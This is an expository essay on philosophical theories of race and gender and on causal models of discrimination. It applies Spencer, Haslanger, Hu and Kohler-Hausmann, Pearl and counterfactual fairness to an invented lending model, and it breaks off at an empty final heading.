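Quayshawn Spencer thinks that race, in one common American sense, is biologically real. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Race*, Spencer counts a thing as biologically real if successful biology uses it. Population geneticists have identified five continental populations, and the Office of Management and Budget's racial categories correspond to them. Americans often see these categories on forms and tend to use them when reporting their own race. Spencer concludes that they are then referring to groups that population geneticists recognize. The groups need not have sharp boundaries, since many species don't either. Spencer also accepts that "race" has other meanings.

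Critics reply that biology does not fix the number of groups. Race accounts for only about 7% of the difference between two people in any one gene, so researchers have to combine many genes and tell their software how many clusters to find. With four clusters, they get European, Asian, Amerindian and African groups. With two, only the African and Amerindian groups remain. The official categories have also changed. Spencer's five populations fit the five races of the 1997 federal standard, but none matches the Hispanic or Latino category or the Middle Eastern or North African category in the 2024 revision.

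On this theory, the 20 points could reflect ancestry that the lender has not measured. But Mallon notes that two populations could be isolated from each other and still not differ in any gene or visible trait. So the fact that DNA clusters into five populations is no reason to expect those populations to repay loans differently. To keep the column on biological grounds, the lender would need evidence that ancestry itself affects repayment.

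Medicine sometimes has such evidence. The philosopher Ian Hacking defends recruiting African American bone marrow donors, because African American patients are more likely to find a match among them. Recruiters can use race to decide where to look for donors, but once a donor comes forward, they use a tissue test instead to find out who matches. Dorothy Roberts objects that using race in medicine supports ideas of biological hierarchy. Someone could share that worry and still accept Spencer's biological claims.

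### Races as a mistake

Anthony Appiah and Naomi Zack have argued that there are no races. If "race" means what people historically took it to mean, a group with an essence, then it refers to nothing. If it instead refers to whatever biological groups lie behind people's use of the word, then races would be populations whose members mostly have children with one another. No large racial group in America is isolated enough to qualify, although the Amish (Appiah's example) or Irish Protestants (Zack's) might. A theory that counts the Amish as a race but not Black Americans is no longer about the groups people call races.

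Haslanger (2019), in *Tracing the Sociopolitical Reality of Race*, replies that people can be badly wrong about a thing and still be talking about it. Hippocrates thought too much black bile caused cancer, but he was still treating cancer. Haslanger also thinks skeptics will struggle to explain present inequality. They can blame false beliefs about race, but correcting those beliefs would not move money into poor neighborhoods or stop US schools from depending on local property taxes. Appiah still denies that races are real, but he now accepts that racial labels create social identities that people live by.

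A skeptic believes that the group column records a false classification. The 20 points remain in the data because the people whom officials put in group 1 do default more often. A skeptic could argue for dropping the column because every use of a racial label helps sustain a false belief, but would also have to judge that this harm outweighs the blind model's errors. Those errors include predicting a 31% risk for members of group 0 whose true risk is 15%.

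A skeptic about race could also keep the race column but rename it. In *Replacing Race* (2017), Adam Hochman argues that there are no races, only racialized groups, which are roughly groups that people treat as races. A lender who renamed the column "racialized as Black" would get the same predictions. Daniel Wodak suggests asking which uses of racial terms are wrong instead of whether to abolish the terms. A skeptic who took this approach could object to using race in a loan model but accept using it to audit the same model.

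### Races by appearance and ancestry

Constructionists agree with skeptics about the biology but hold that people have made races real by sorting one another into them. Mallon calls the least demanding version "thin constructionism." On this view, someone is Black because of their ancestry and superficial features such as skin color and hair. These matter only because a community uses them to classify people.

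Mallon finds this view in the work of Charles Mills, who used hypothetical cases to work out how people decide what race someone is. But Mills is hard to classify, because his criteria include culture, experience and self-identification as well as body and ancestry, and would also fit a thicker theory.

Thin constructionism fits much everyday usage and does not rely on disputed biological claims, but it does not explain why race matters to people. Someone who knows only that a group shares a skin color and an ancestry cannot tell whether its members are rich or poor, or whether the police stop them more often. Many constructionists want a theory in which a person's race implies something important about their life.

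On the thin view, the 20 points could come from how other people respond to appearance. Suppose employers lay off dark-skinned workers first. Those workers will miss more loan payments, and the race column will predict the missed payments, but only because it is a rough proxy for what employers see. A measure of skin tone, or a rating of how strangers classify the person, would be a closer proxy.

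Rose (2022), in *A Constructivist Perspective on Empirical Discrimination Research*, similarly proposes that researchers studying discrimination measure how differently people perceive two individuals' racial identities, instead of relying on race as the dataset codes it. Suppose employers receive identical résumés with one of two sets of names. They read the first set as Black 70% of the time and the second set 10% of the time, a difference of 60 percentage points, and they call back the first set 3 percentage points less often. If the names affect callbacks only through perceived race, being perceived as Black lowers the callback rate by 3 / 0.6 = 5 percentage points. A researcher who coded the first set as Black and the second as White would underestimate this effect as 3 points.

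US lenders could not use skin tone instead of race, because color is a protected attribute too. Appearance is also sometimes the wrong thing to measure. *The Neutrality Fallacy* (2024) gives the example of first-episode psychosis, for which self-identified race is a known risk factor. Individual experiences of discrimination appear to underlie this. A record of someone's appearance does not capture those experiences, but questions about them might.

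Whether to drop the column depends on whose responses cause the gap. If employers cause the extra defaults, the risk is real, and deleting the column hides some of it. If the lender's own staff give up sooner on late payers who look a certain way, part of the 20-point gap does not reflect real risk, and the lender should correct the label before arguing about inputs.

### Race as a social position

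Thick constructionists build the way society treats people into race itself. Haslanger gives an exact definition. A group is racialized in a given society if its members are all and only the people

1. whom others observe or imagine to have bodily features that they take as evidence of ancestry from a certain region,
2. whom these features mark, in that society's ideology, as suited to a position that is in fact subordinate or privileged, and
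3. whose being marked in this way plays a part in their systematic subordination or privilege.

On this account, races are racialized groups. White Americans are one because being marked as white privileges them. A Hmong woman in Laos who has never heard the word "Asian" is Asian in the American sense because of how Americans would treat her if she came to the United States.

Other thick theories emphasize different social facts. For Adrian Piper, Black Americans share the experience of living with a label that a racist society gives them. Michael Root holds that races exist only where people are classified by race, so on his view there were no races in ancient Athens, and someone who is Black in the United States may not be Black in Brazil. Paul Taylor asks skeptics why we can't say that identifying people by race creates races. The legal scholar Ian Haney López studied an example of this,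 the court decisions about which immigrants counted as White and could therefore become US citizens.

One good argument for the thick view starts from what makes discrimination wrong. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann complain that models represent race and sex as traits like attached earlobes. An employer who turned away everyone with attached earlobes would be irrational and perhaps mean. But because nobody's social status depends on their earlobes, the rejection would lack the social meaning that makes sex discrimination distinctively wrong.

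Joshua Glasgow objects that we can always imagine the social facts disappearing while race stays. If every racial inequality ended tonight, most people would say there would still be Black people tomorrow. Chike Jeffers, a constructionist, wants a theory that allows races to continue as equals with distinct cultures, and writes that there is joy in being Black as well as disadvantage. Haslanger agrees that racial identities can be valuable, but finds it problematic that cultural groups in a just world would restrict membership by ancestry and looks.

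#### Replacing the column with a direct measure

On the thick view, belonging to group 1 means occupying a certain social position, and the 20 points may be part of that position, but that would not explain the 20 points. Haslanger points out that if racial privilege helps White Americans do better in education, we still want to know how it does so.

Suppose the whole difference comes from relatives' savings. In group 0, 10% of borrowers have no relative who could cover a missed payment, and in group 1, 60% have none. Lacking such a relative adds 40 points to the risk of default in either group, and within each group it is unrelated to the credit file. The default rate is then

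0.01 + 0.10x + 0.40w

where x is 1 for a thin file and w is 1 for a borrower with no such relative. Averaging over w gives the old formula again. For thick files, the rate is 0.01 + 0.40 × 0.1 = 5% in group 0 and 0.01 + 0.40 × 0.6 = 25% in group 1.

| Borrowers with thick files | Model with race | Model with relatives' savings |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0, relatives can help | 5% | 1% |
| Group 0, no relative can help | 5% | 41% |
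| Group 1, relatives can help | 25% | 1% |
| Group 1, no relative can help | 25% | 41% |

The model with race predicts the correct average for each group but is wrong about every kind of borrower in the table. Replacing race with relatives' savings corrects these errors and makes the group term zero. The gap between the groups' average predictions stays at the true 26 points, about twice the gap under the blind model. Direct measures will not spare group 1 the effects of past exclusion, because a good measure records those effects more accurately.

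Controlling for an imperfect measure of family wealth leaves much of the group term in place. Suppose the lender asks about relatives' savings on a form, and the answers are right 80% of the time in both groups. Among borrowers who report that no relative could help, members of group 1 would still default 22 percentage points more often than members of group 0 with the same file. Among borrowers who report that a relative could help, the difference would be 10 points. A researcher who controlled for family wealth using these answers could easily mistake the remaining difference for a biological effect, although all of it comes from wrong answers on the form.

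A thick constructionist who wants accurate predictions should therefore use direct measures where good ones exist and otherwise keep the race column. One who thinks that borrowers should not be disadvantaged by their grandparents' exclusion should drop both race and the question about savings. The choice would be different in Brazil, where Haslanger notes that education and class partly determine a person's race, so a race column would already contain some of the information in the direct measures.

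### Gender as position and as identity

In earlier work, Haslanger defined "woman" in a parallel way, as someone who is subordinated partly because others observe or imagine her to have bodily features that they take as evidence of a female role in reproduction. Katharine Jenkins objected that this definition excludes some trans women. If everyone around a trans woman sees her as a man, she does not meet it. Jenkins therefore recognizes a second sense of gender, based on identity.

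Neither sense implies whether a group term will raise or lower a model's predictions. Haslanger's definition makes subordination part of being a woman, yet women in the lending audit defaulted less often than men, and adding gender corrected a model that had overestimated their risk. Someone who wants to help women could accept the definition and still favor including gender in the model because it corrects that error.

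Which sense to record depends on the task. Dong and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, treat identity as primary but accept that perceived gender or social position matters for some purposes. An auditor testing whether recruiters reject people with women's names needs to know how recruiters perceive those names, and software that guesses gender from names may estimate this well. The same software is useless for detecting discrimination against transgender and nonbinary applicants, and can misgender them.

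Dong and Wang conclude that guessing people's gender can measure sexism against women accurately and still be illegitimate, because it limits people's ability to determine their own gender. They would allow it only for measuring or addressing group disparities, and only when no other reasonable method would bring the same benefit. This exception would not cover a lender who guessed each applicant's gender to set an interest rate.

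### What a theory leaves open

Mallon argues that skeptics, constructionists and population naturalists mostly agree about the facts. All of them can accept that people assign races by skin color, body type and ancestry, that these labels affect lives, and that human populations were once more isolated from one another. They disagree about whether to call any of this "race". A skeptic and a constructionist might agree that the government owes compensation to the same people, but the skeptic would call them "people whom the government classified as Black" and the constructionist would call them "Black people".

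Theories of race also do not settle which inputs to use, and constructionists are on both sides. When the American Thoracic Society recommended lung equations without race, it cited the fact that racial categories vary between countries and over time. Other constructionists want to conserve racial categories because society has distributed resources and opportunities by race, and policies such as affirmative action need to identify the people this disadvantaged. Haslanger does not derive a policy from her definition either. She thinks it would be wrong to continue present racial practices and also wrong to ignore the harm they have done. In her view, whether to keep using the word "race" is a practical question for well-informed activists at a particular moment.

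Two people can accept Haslanger's definition and know that the 20 points come from relatives' savings, yet disagree about whether to use race as an input because they disagree about what lenders owe borrowers. The first thinks a lender owes each applicant the best available estimate of their risk, and keeps the race column because nobody answers the savings question reliably. The second thinks nobody should pay more because of an injustice to their family, and drops the column. The second person also has to justify the result to members of group 0 with thin credit files, who would pay for about twice their actual risk.

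Their positions can reverse when the prediction has a different purpose. Suppose a charity uses the same model to offer emergency grants to people who are likely to default. Without the race column, the model estimates a 9% risk of default for members of group 1 with thick files, although a quarter of them will default, so the charity will overlook them. The person who wanted to delete the column from the loan model now has a strong reason to keep it.

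The cause of the gap matters too. If half of the 20 points came from staff who recorded defaults too quickly, the first person would no longer have a reason to charge group 1 for that half. In the lung equations, choosing a value for φ, the share of the racial gap that comes from harmful exposures, also means making a causal claim. A doctor who believes that race is a social category can still set φ below 100%, since a social rule can sort people into groups that also differ in ancestry. Two doctors could hold the same theory of race and disagree about whether φ is closer to 26% or 62%.

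A theory of race helps researchers decide what to investigate. Someone who thinks race is a matter of social position will look for differences in savings and treatment, while someone who thinks it is a matter of ancestry may look for genetic differences. Either could be wrong about the cause of a particular gap.

### Acting on the basis of race

In *What is “Race” in Algorithmic Discrimination on the Basis of Race?*, Lily Hu (2024) argues that a theory of race can settle whether a model acts on the basis of race. The puzzle is when a decision based on something correlated with race is a decision based on race. Most researchers try to solve it by distinguishing among the causal effects of race. Hu thinks these attempts fail because the researchers are too timid to say what race is.

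In a talk, Hu (2022) summarizes a thick constructivist view of race. On this view, to have a race is to occupy a social position that people are assigned on the basis of physical traits and that is defined by certain statistical regularities. A model that uses those regularities is therefore acting on the basis of race, even if it has no race column and race did not "cause" its output in the usual sense.

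This claim has radical implications for the credit files. On the usual analysis, only 12 of the 22 points that the blind model adds for a thin file act as a proxy for group membership. But if exclusion from credit is part of being in group 1, all 22 points are based on race. Adding the race column would remove the 12 points, but on this view the remaining 10 would still be based on race.

It is hard to say which regularities are part of race. Past exclusion has also affected incomes, addresses and schooling. If all of these count, a lender can hardly predict default without acting on race, and a ban on acting on race would come close to a ban on pricing by risk. If only some count, Hu needs a way to choose them. A borrower in group 0 with a thin file raises another problem, because they get the same penalty as a member of group 1 but lack the physical traits to which Hu ties the position.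 It is unclear whether the model has treated this borrower on the basis of race or has only harmed them along with people it did treat on that basis.

Even if Hu is right, acting on race need not be wrong, since the charity that offers grants to struggling borrowers would also be acting on race. In *What is perceived when race is perceived*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann allow for this by arguing that studies of discrimination must define just treatment in light of the social differences that define race. So under the thick theory, we still have to ask what lenders owe borrowers.

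#### A reply from mistaken identity

Singh and Wodak (2024), in *Does Race Best Explain Racial Discrimination?*, challenge a related argument, that races must exist because people suffer discrimination for belonging to them. In their example, an employer rejects an application after seeing the name Jamal on it. In one version Jamal is Black, and in the other he is White. The employer does the same thing each time, so the two rejections should have the same explanation. The employer's belief that Jamal is Black explains both, but Jamal's being Black cannot explain the second, because in that version he is White.

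Nathanial Burrage, a Black man who worked at FedEx, sued the company for harassment in which he was treated as Mexican. The court sided with FedEx, holding that Title VII does not cover people who are wrongly perceived to have a certain national origin. Other courts have protected people in this position. Singh and Wodak think Burrage's case counts against the idea that only the victim's real group membership makes an act discriminatory.

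Their argument suggests a rival to Hu's account of algorithms, though it is not aimed at that account. If racial attitudes explain discrimination, it matters why group 1 defaults more often. Staff who give up too soon on late payers in group 1 may be acting on such attitudes, and a model trained on their records will reproduce the effect of those attitudes. But if the gap in defaults comes from relatives' savings, a blind model's predictions need not reflect anyone's current attitudes. The second model might then be unfair without discriminating by race. On Hu's account, both models could be acting on race.

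The argument from mistaken identity works well for individual decisions like the employer's but is harder to extend to long-lasting patterns. If everybody's racial attitudes improved overnight, schools that depend on property taxes would still have less money in poor neighborhoods, which is why Haslanger thinks attitudes alone explain too little.

### Choosing inputs by their results

A lender might reasonably ask why it needs a theory of race. It could train one model with race as an input and one without, count the defaults, refusals and overcharges under each, and choose the model with the better results. The earlier comparisons of blind, aware and averaged models used this approach without defining race.

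Mallon gives this approach some support. He thinks philosophers are unlikely to agree on a theory of what racial words refer to, and that disputes about racial language should depend instead on practical and moral considerations. Mills likewise wrote, in a passage Singh and Wodak quote, that what races are, or whether they exist, matters less to racial justice than it first appears.

This is good advice for someone who already has suitable groups and a suitable outcome. Choosing them is harder. Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans, and two models approve them at different rates:

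| Applicants | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 who call themselves Black and whom strangers see as Black | 60% | 50% |
| 100 whom strangers see as Black but who tick only "Hispanic or Latino" | 40% | 60% |
| 800 others | 70% | 70% |

When race is classified by applicants' own answers, the approval rate for Black applicants is 7 percentage points below everyone else's with model A and 19 points below with model B, so A looks fairer. When race is classified by appearance, the gaps are 20 points with A and 15 with B, so B looks fairer. Data on more applicants would not resolve the disagreement. The lender has to decide which kind of racial disadvantage it wants to avoid, much as Hanna and colleagues recommend choosing the dimension of race that fits the harm.

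Fairness researchers make such choices whenever they test a model by race. Abdu (2023), summarizing the study that found 14 racial classification schemes in their papers, observes that these researchers now help drive racial classification, a role that traditionally belonged to institutions like the state. Researchers who copy categories from an earlier dataset still rely on someone's view of which differences matter.

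Using a race column also affects the people who read it. According to *The Neutrality Fallacy*, medical professionals often mistake a social cause of a racial gap for a biological one, and race-corrected models reinforce the mistake. Ludwig, in *Understanding Race*, argues that defining race as a position in a hierarchy would help the public reason about the causes of inequality, while biological and cultural definitions encourage people to confuse causes with correlates. A hospital that ignores such effects leaves out a possible harm of the column, but to account for them it needs some idea of what readers are getting wrong.

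The choice of label raises a similar problem. Suppose borrowers can avoid a recorded default by getting money from relatives within a week of a missed payment. A lender that scores its models on recorded defaults will treat relatives' help as part of a borrower's reliability. Someone who attributes the lack of such help to past exclusion might prefer to predict who would repay if every borrower had an extra month. The two labels could favor different inputs, and the lender would have to try the longer deadline to find out whether they do.

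## The argument that race and gender cannot be isolated as causes

A lender might turn a woman down because of her sex, or because of a low income that results from employers paying women less. Her sex contributes to the refusal in both cases, but less directly in the second. Some fairness researchers define discrimination in terms of this difference and use causal models to measure it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that these models misrepresent what sex is. If they are right, a lender that uses income but leaves out sex needs to justify that choice with more than the claim that income is an effect of sex.

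### Sex as a node with arrows

In a structural causal model, each variable is a function of its direct causes. The model's diagram has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, when the university admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. The gap vanished within departments, and some departments admitted women at slightly higher rates. Women had applied more often than men to departments with many applicants for each place.

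The usual diagram has arrows from sex to department, from department to admission, and from sex straight to admission. Its equations are

department = f(sex)

admission = g(sex, department)

A hypothetical university with two departments can reproduce the Berkeley figures. Suppose math admits 60% of its applicants and history admits 20%, and neither considers sex. If 60% of the men apply to math and the rest apply to history, the university admits 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 20% = 44% of men. If 37.5% of the women apply to math and the rest apply to history, it admits 0.375 × 60% + 0.625 × 20% = 35% of women. The whole 9-point gap arises because a larger share of men apply to the department with the higher admission rate.

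Researchers separate the two routes with interventions, which set one variable to a chosen value and leave the other equations unchanged. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed this approach, writes an intervention as do(x). To see what interventions can measure, suppose the math department admits only 52% of women, which lowers women's overall rate to 32%.

- **Controlled direct effect.** Send every applicant to the same department and change only their sex. The effect is 8 percentage points in math and zero in history.
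- **Natural direct effect.** Let women apply where they do now and change only the sex that the committees see. Their admission rate rises from 32% to 35%, a smaller effect because most of them don't apply to math.
- **Indirect effect.** Leave women's sex as it is but give them the men's pattern of applications. In the original example, where both departments ignore sex, this raises their rate by the full 9 points.

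Pearl equates the direct effect with intentional discrimination. In support, *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013) cites a US appeals court, which said the central question is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Supreme Court described a similar test in 2020, when it told courts to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think this is at best an incomplete account of employment law, which also forbids using sex as one motivating factor among several.

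*A causal framework for discovering and removing direct and indirect discrimination* (2016) goes further by counting indirect effects as discrimination if they pass through "redlining attributes", which would naturally include zip codes. It treats effects that pass through other attributes as explainable. Someone has to sort the attributes into these two groups without help from the equations.

### Counterfactual fairness

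Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, apply the same tools to individual predictions. A prediction is fair to a person if it would have been the same had they belonged to a different group. Formally,

P(Ŷ_A←a(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_A←a′(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

The equation describes a person whose protected attribute A has the value a and whose other recorded features X have the values x. The left side is the chance that the model predicts y for this person with their actual attribute. The right side is the chance that it would predict y if an intervention had set their attribute to a′. The two must be equal for every prediction and every possible value of the attribute. U stands for background factors that the causal model does not explain.

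The invented lending example can illustrate the calculation's three steps. Suppose each borrower has a background number u, spread evenly between 0 and 1. A borrower's credit file is thin if u is below 0.2 in group 0, or below 0.8 in group 1. The blind model predicts a 31% risk for a member of group 1 with a thin file.

1. Infer the background from the data. This borrower's u lies between 0 and 0.8.
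2. Set the group to 0.
3. Work out what else changes. The file would now be thin only if u were below 0.2, which has a chance of 0.2 / 0.8 = 25%.

In group 0, the borrower would therefore have a 25% chance of a 31% prediction and a 75% chance of a 9% prediction, for an average of 14.5%, so the blind model fails the test. But the data do not determine these equations. If files in group 0 were thin only when u was above 0.8, the shares of thin files would be the same, and this borrower would certainly have had a thick file. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the equations is a strong assumption.

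The simplest way to make a model counterfactually fair is to use only features that do not depend on the protected attribute. Deleting only the attribute can make the model less fair. "Counterfactual Fairness" gives an example in which aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents, while members of one race also prefer red cars but drive like everyone else. An insurer that uses car color without race overcharges members of that race. If the insurer includes race in a linear model, it can subtract the part of the preference that comes from race, which makes its predictions counterfactually fair.

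Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, say the definition of counterfactual fairness implicitly assumes that everything else about the person stays the same. Kusner and colleagues, however, hold constant only what does not causally depend on the attribute. In the Berkeley example, a woman who applied to history has a 20% chance of admission. If everything else stays the same, she would have the same chance as a man, but if her choice of department can change too, she might have applied to math, where the chance is 60%. Admissions can therefore fail counterfactual fairness even when sex has no direct effect on them.

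Some researchers doubt that the causal model adds much. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that counterfactual fairness amounts to demographic parity, which means giving each group the same distribution of predictions. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) disputes this. A model can satisfy parity without being counterfactually fair. Suppose half of each group had thin credit files, but every borrower would have had the opposite kind of file in the other group. Predictions based on the file would then satisfy parity, but switching a borrower's group would always change the prediction. A lender that doubts it can know what file a borrower would have had in the other group could still compare the groups' predictions.

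### Whether anyone has to be able to change a person's race

The statisticians Donald Rubin and Paul Holland raised an older objection to treating race as a cause, with the slogan "no causation without manipulation". *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) summarizes their view that race and gender cannot be treatments because nobody can meaningfully assign them to a person.

In *On the Interpretation of do(x)*, Pearl (2019) replies that an intervention need not be physically possible, so researchers can apply do(x) to race just as they can to variables that people are able to change. Scientists can likewise say what the moon causes, although nobody can move it. Pearl says the result may be useful, for example by showing a theoretical limit on what future interventions might achieve or by constraining estimates for interventions that people can already carry out.

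*Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019) counters that economists have often studied something better defined, such as the effect of changing how employers perceive an applicant's race. Pearl accepts that different ways of changing a variable may have different results but considers this irrelevant to what do(x) means. That is a reasonable position on the definition, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to know whether "had she been White" means a different appearance at the interview or a different childhood.

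Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that the debate about manipulation misses the main problem. In a 1984 television sketch, the comedian Eddie Murphy puts on white makeup to see how New Yorkers treat him as a White man, which is one way around the practical obstacle to manipulating race. But Kohler-Hausmann objects that anyone who says the makeup isolates the effect of race has reduced race to the signs by which people recognize it. Pearl's reply works against Holland but does not address this objection.

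### The argument in premises

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument against the diagrams goes roughly like this:

1. A causal model can separate the direct effects of sex from its indirect effects only if it is modular, meaning that each mechanism can change without changing the others.
2. In a modular model, sex keeps its meaning when someone changes its supposed effects, such as which departments women apply to.
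3. Many of these supposed effects are constitutive of sex as a social status. They are part of what makes it the status it is.
4. Changing them would therefore change what sex is, so a diagram that shows sex as a separate node misdescribes it.

The need for modularity is the least controversial part of the argument. To hold department fixed while changing sex, a researcher replaces one equation and assumes the other stays the same. There is some dispute about whether real systems work this way. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright gives the example of a carburetor, where the equations for gas flow all depend on one another. Pearl answers that we can imagine stopping one part, even if no tool could do so. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that a social category would become something else if we did that, just as a water molecule that loses a hydrogen atom is no longer water. But this comparison assumes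 that patterns of application are part of sex as hydrogen is part of water, which the third premise has to establish.

Another option is to drop the assumption of modularity. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) uses "backtracking" counterfactuals, which keep the causal laws intact and vary the background conditions that would have had to differ for the person to belong to another group. However, this changes the question from what an employer would have done to what kind of history the applicant would have had.

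The step from modularity to meaning is more doubtful. Modularity is a condition on equations. In the Berkeley case, it implies that if women began applying to math as often as men, each department would keep treating its applicants as it does now. That could be false, because a committee that associates math with men might judge applicants differently when half of them are women. A causal modeler could then repair the model by adding a variable for the committee's expectations that depends on who applied in earlier years. This repair wouldn't require deciding whether the meaning of sex had changed.

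The modeler would still have conceded that estimates from a world in which math is mostly male may not hold in a world where it isn't. Phenomenal World's *Direct Effects* (2020) makes this point about studies that calculate how much of the racial gap in police killings would remain if Black and White people had the same incomes. Such a calculation assumes that police would treat Black people of a given income as they do now, even after the distribution of income had changed. This objection is strong, and it does not depend on any theory of what race is.

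### What Catholicism has to do with it

Constitutive relations are easy to mistake for causal ones because either can explain why something is so. A thrown rock breaks a window a moment later, so the rock is a cause. A borrower's car loan is part of their total debt, not a cause of it. Nobody could pay off the car loan, leave the other debts alone and keep the total the same. A causal diagram with an arrow from total debt to the car loan would be wrong, however well it fitted the data.

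Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main illustration is a diagram of religion, with arrows from a node for "Catholic" to belief in the resurrection, belief in papal infallibility and attendance at Sunday Mass. If the diagram were modular, we could replace Sunday Mass with Saturday services at a synagogue for every Catholic without changing what being Catholic means or its other effects, which is absurd. Reversing the arrows does not help, because it is unclear what these beliefs and practices would be if they had nothing to do with Catholicism.

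Hu and Kohler-Hausmann admit that one can change a feature for a single person without changing the category, but they don't think this rescues the diagram. Many Catholics reject papal infallibility, and a researcher could easily describe one to an employer and see what the employer does. But the pope remains a Catholic figure whatever one candidate believes, so the employer will see a Catholic who rejects a Catholic doctrine, and the researcher will not have measured the effect of Catholicism separately from the pope's role in it. Causal diagrams are also supposed to describe general relations in society, which a single candidate does not change.

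The concession matters more than they allow. Employers and admissions committees mostly decide about one person at a time, in a society that stays the same while they decide. A $100 bill buys groceries only because other people accept it. Giving one to a single person has a definite effect, although the paper alone doesn't produce it, and giving everyone a million of them would change what each was worth. Similarly, changing "female" to "male" on one application can have a definite effect on the committee, but it would be wrong to describe this as the effect of a body apart from the meaning people give to bodies.

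This kind of change is even simpler to make in a predictive model. Anyone with access to the aware lending model can change a borrower's group from 0 to 1 and see the predicted risk rise by 20 points, without needing a theory of race. But the same test always gives zero for a blind model, because it has no group entry to change. A developer can therefore meet a standard of "no direct effect" just by deleting the group column.

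Sex is also less like Catholicism than the argument suggests, because a woman who applies to math is no less a woman. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann distinguish what makes someone a member of a category from what makes the category what it is, and their claim that math is a "male-y thing" is about the category. But the department node represents one applicant's choice. Men's higher rate of applying to math could be part of what sex means in our society even if one woman's choice of history was an effect of her sex. They can reply that the arrow from sex to department summarizes the general pattern, so removing it for everyone would also remove the pattern. That reply supports their argument for changes to a whole society, but not for a change to one application.

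A thin constructionist, who thinks membership depends only on bodily or ancestral traits, rejects the third premise. On this view, society has attached expectations about math to people with certain bodies, and those expectations are ordinary effects of how others respond to them. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann leave a full defense of their own view to others. They offer no test for which features are constitutive, and say that even papal infallibility might not be constitutive.

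### Attached earlobes

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann base their argument on what makes discrimination wrong. Rejecting people for attached earlobes is not wrong in the special way that sex discrimination is, because earlobes have no social meaning. But if a society steered people with attached earlobes away from math and toward the humanities, and treated them differently in many other ways, rejecting them would begin to resemble sex discrimination, although their ears would be the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that belonging to an earlobe category in that society would consist of more than having the earlobes, and that the same must already be true of sex if sex discrimination is a special wrong.

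A thin constructionist can agree with everything in this argument except the conclusion, because social conditions can make an act worse without being part of what the act targets. Stealing $50 from someone who cannot afford food is worse than stealing it from a millionaire, but the victim's poverty is not part of what $50 is. Likewise, the treatment of women can explain why it is especially wrong to reject someone for being a woman, even if a woman is simply someone with a certain kind of body. The earlobe case gives us good reason to mention social facts in a theory of discrimination, but it does not show that those facts belong in the definition of sex.

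This leaves the third premise without enough independent support. People who already hold a thick theory of sex or race have reason to accept it, and for them the rest of the argument is fairly persuasive.

### Discrimination as a moral description

Kohler-Hausmann had earlier used the idea of constitution to explain what discrimination is. The philosopher Bernard Williams called words like "coward" and "brutality" thick ethical concepts, because they describe and judge at the same time. Kohler-Hausmann argues that "discrimination" is one of them, and that an act is discriminatory if it acts on or reproduces some aspect of a social category in a morally objectionable way. To identify a discriminatory act, we need to know what the category consists of and what justice requires, and Kohler-Hausmann deliberately leaves both questions open.

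An imaginary island shows why the usual test might fall short. Its ruling class, the Royals, wear purple capes and carry sticks, and everyone else steps off the sidewalk when a Royal approaches. A visiting anthropologist could put a cape on a commoner and find that people now step aside. To know whether this was a humiliation or a sensible way of sharing a narrow sidewalk, she would also have to learn what being Royal means there.

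The experiment would still show that people respond to the cape, which rules out the possibility that they just enjoy walking in the road. A court similarly needs evidence of what an employer was responding to, and changing one detail of an application is a good way to get it. Kohler-Hausmann accepts that such experiments can be evidence of discrimination and denies only that they work by isolating race.

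Treating race as a trait with one correct value can also make evidence harder to use. In 2015 a federal judge ruled against the Justice Department in a case about traffic stops in Alamance County, North Carolina. For one study, two observers had sat by the road and noted which drivers looked Hispanic, but the judge excluded it because their judgments were subjective. Yet officers deciding whom to stop would also have relied on how drivers looked.

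### Which version of the person

Kasirzadeh and Smart ask which theories of race a counterfactual definition of fairness can use. It cannot use skepticism, because skeptics think there are no races to change. The paper describes constructionists as keeping the concept of race in order to fight injustice, so the concept arguably cannot be varied separately from that purpose. That may leave only the theory that races are biological types, which Kasirzadeh and Smart consider scientifically outdated.

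This argument rules out too much. Skeptics and thin constructionists can both ask what would have happened if people had classified someone differently. Nor does a concept's purpose usually stop us from imagining that it applied to somebody else. For example, we keep the concept of a refugee in order to protect people, but we can still ask whether a landlord would have accepted a tenant who wasn't a refugee.

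Their point about similarity is better. Philosophers often evaluate "if Nora had not been Latina, she would have been admitted" by looking at the possible worlds most similar to ours in which Nora is not Latina. Which worlds are most similar depends on what we choose to keep. Jessica, in *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML*, a post on a statistics blog, quotes an example from Hu about Jamal, a Black student with a grade average of 3.7 at a school described as mostly Black. His White counterpart could have several different records:

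- 3.7 at the same school, if only race changes
- 3.9 at the same school, adjusting for the racial gap in grades there
- 3.82 at a mostly White school nearby, adjusting for the national gap

An employer might call back one of these students and not another. Under Kusner and colleagues' definition, the causal model must determine which student to compare with Jamal, but we cannot infer which school he would have attended from grades at two schools. A commenter on the post defends Pearl by saying that his question concerns only what the employer intended. The student with the same record is the right comparison for that question, but not for asking whether Jamal's school put him at a disadvantage.

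Kasirzadeh and Smart propose ten sets of questions for developers to answer before using such counterfactuals, rather than a ban on them. The questions include what the developers take race to be, whom they consulted about it, and why their way of comparing possible worlds is appropriate. Answering them all would not guarantee a fair model, but others could see which version of Nora or Jamal the developers had in mind.

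### Whether class would have to go too

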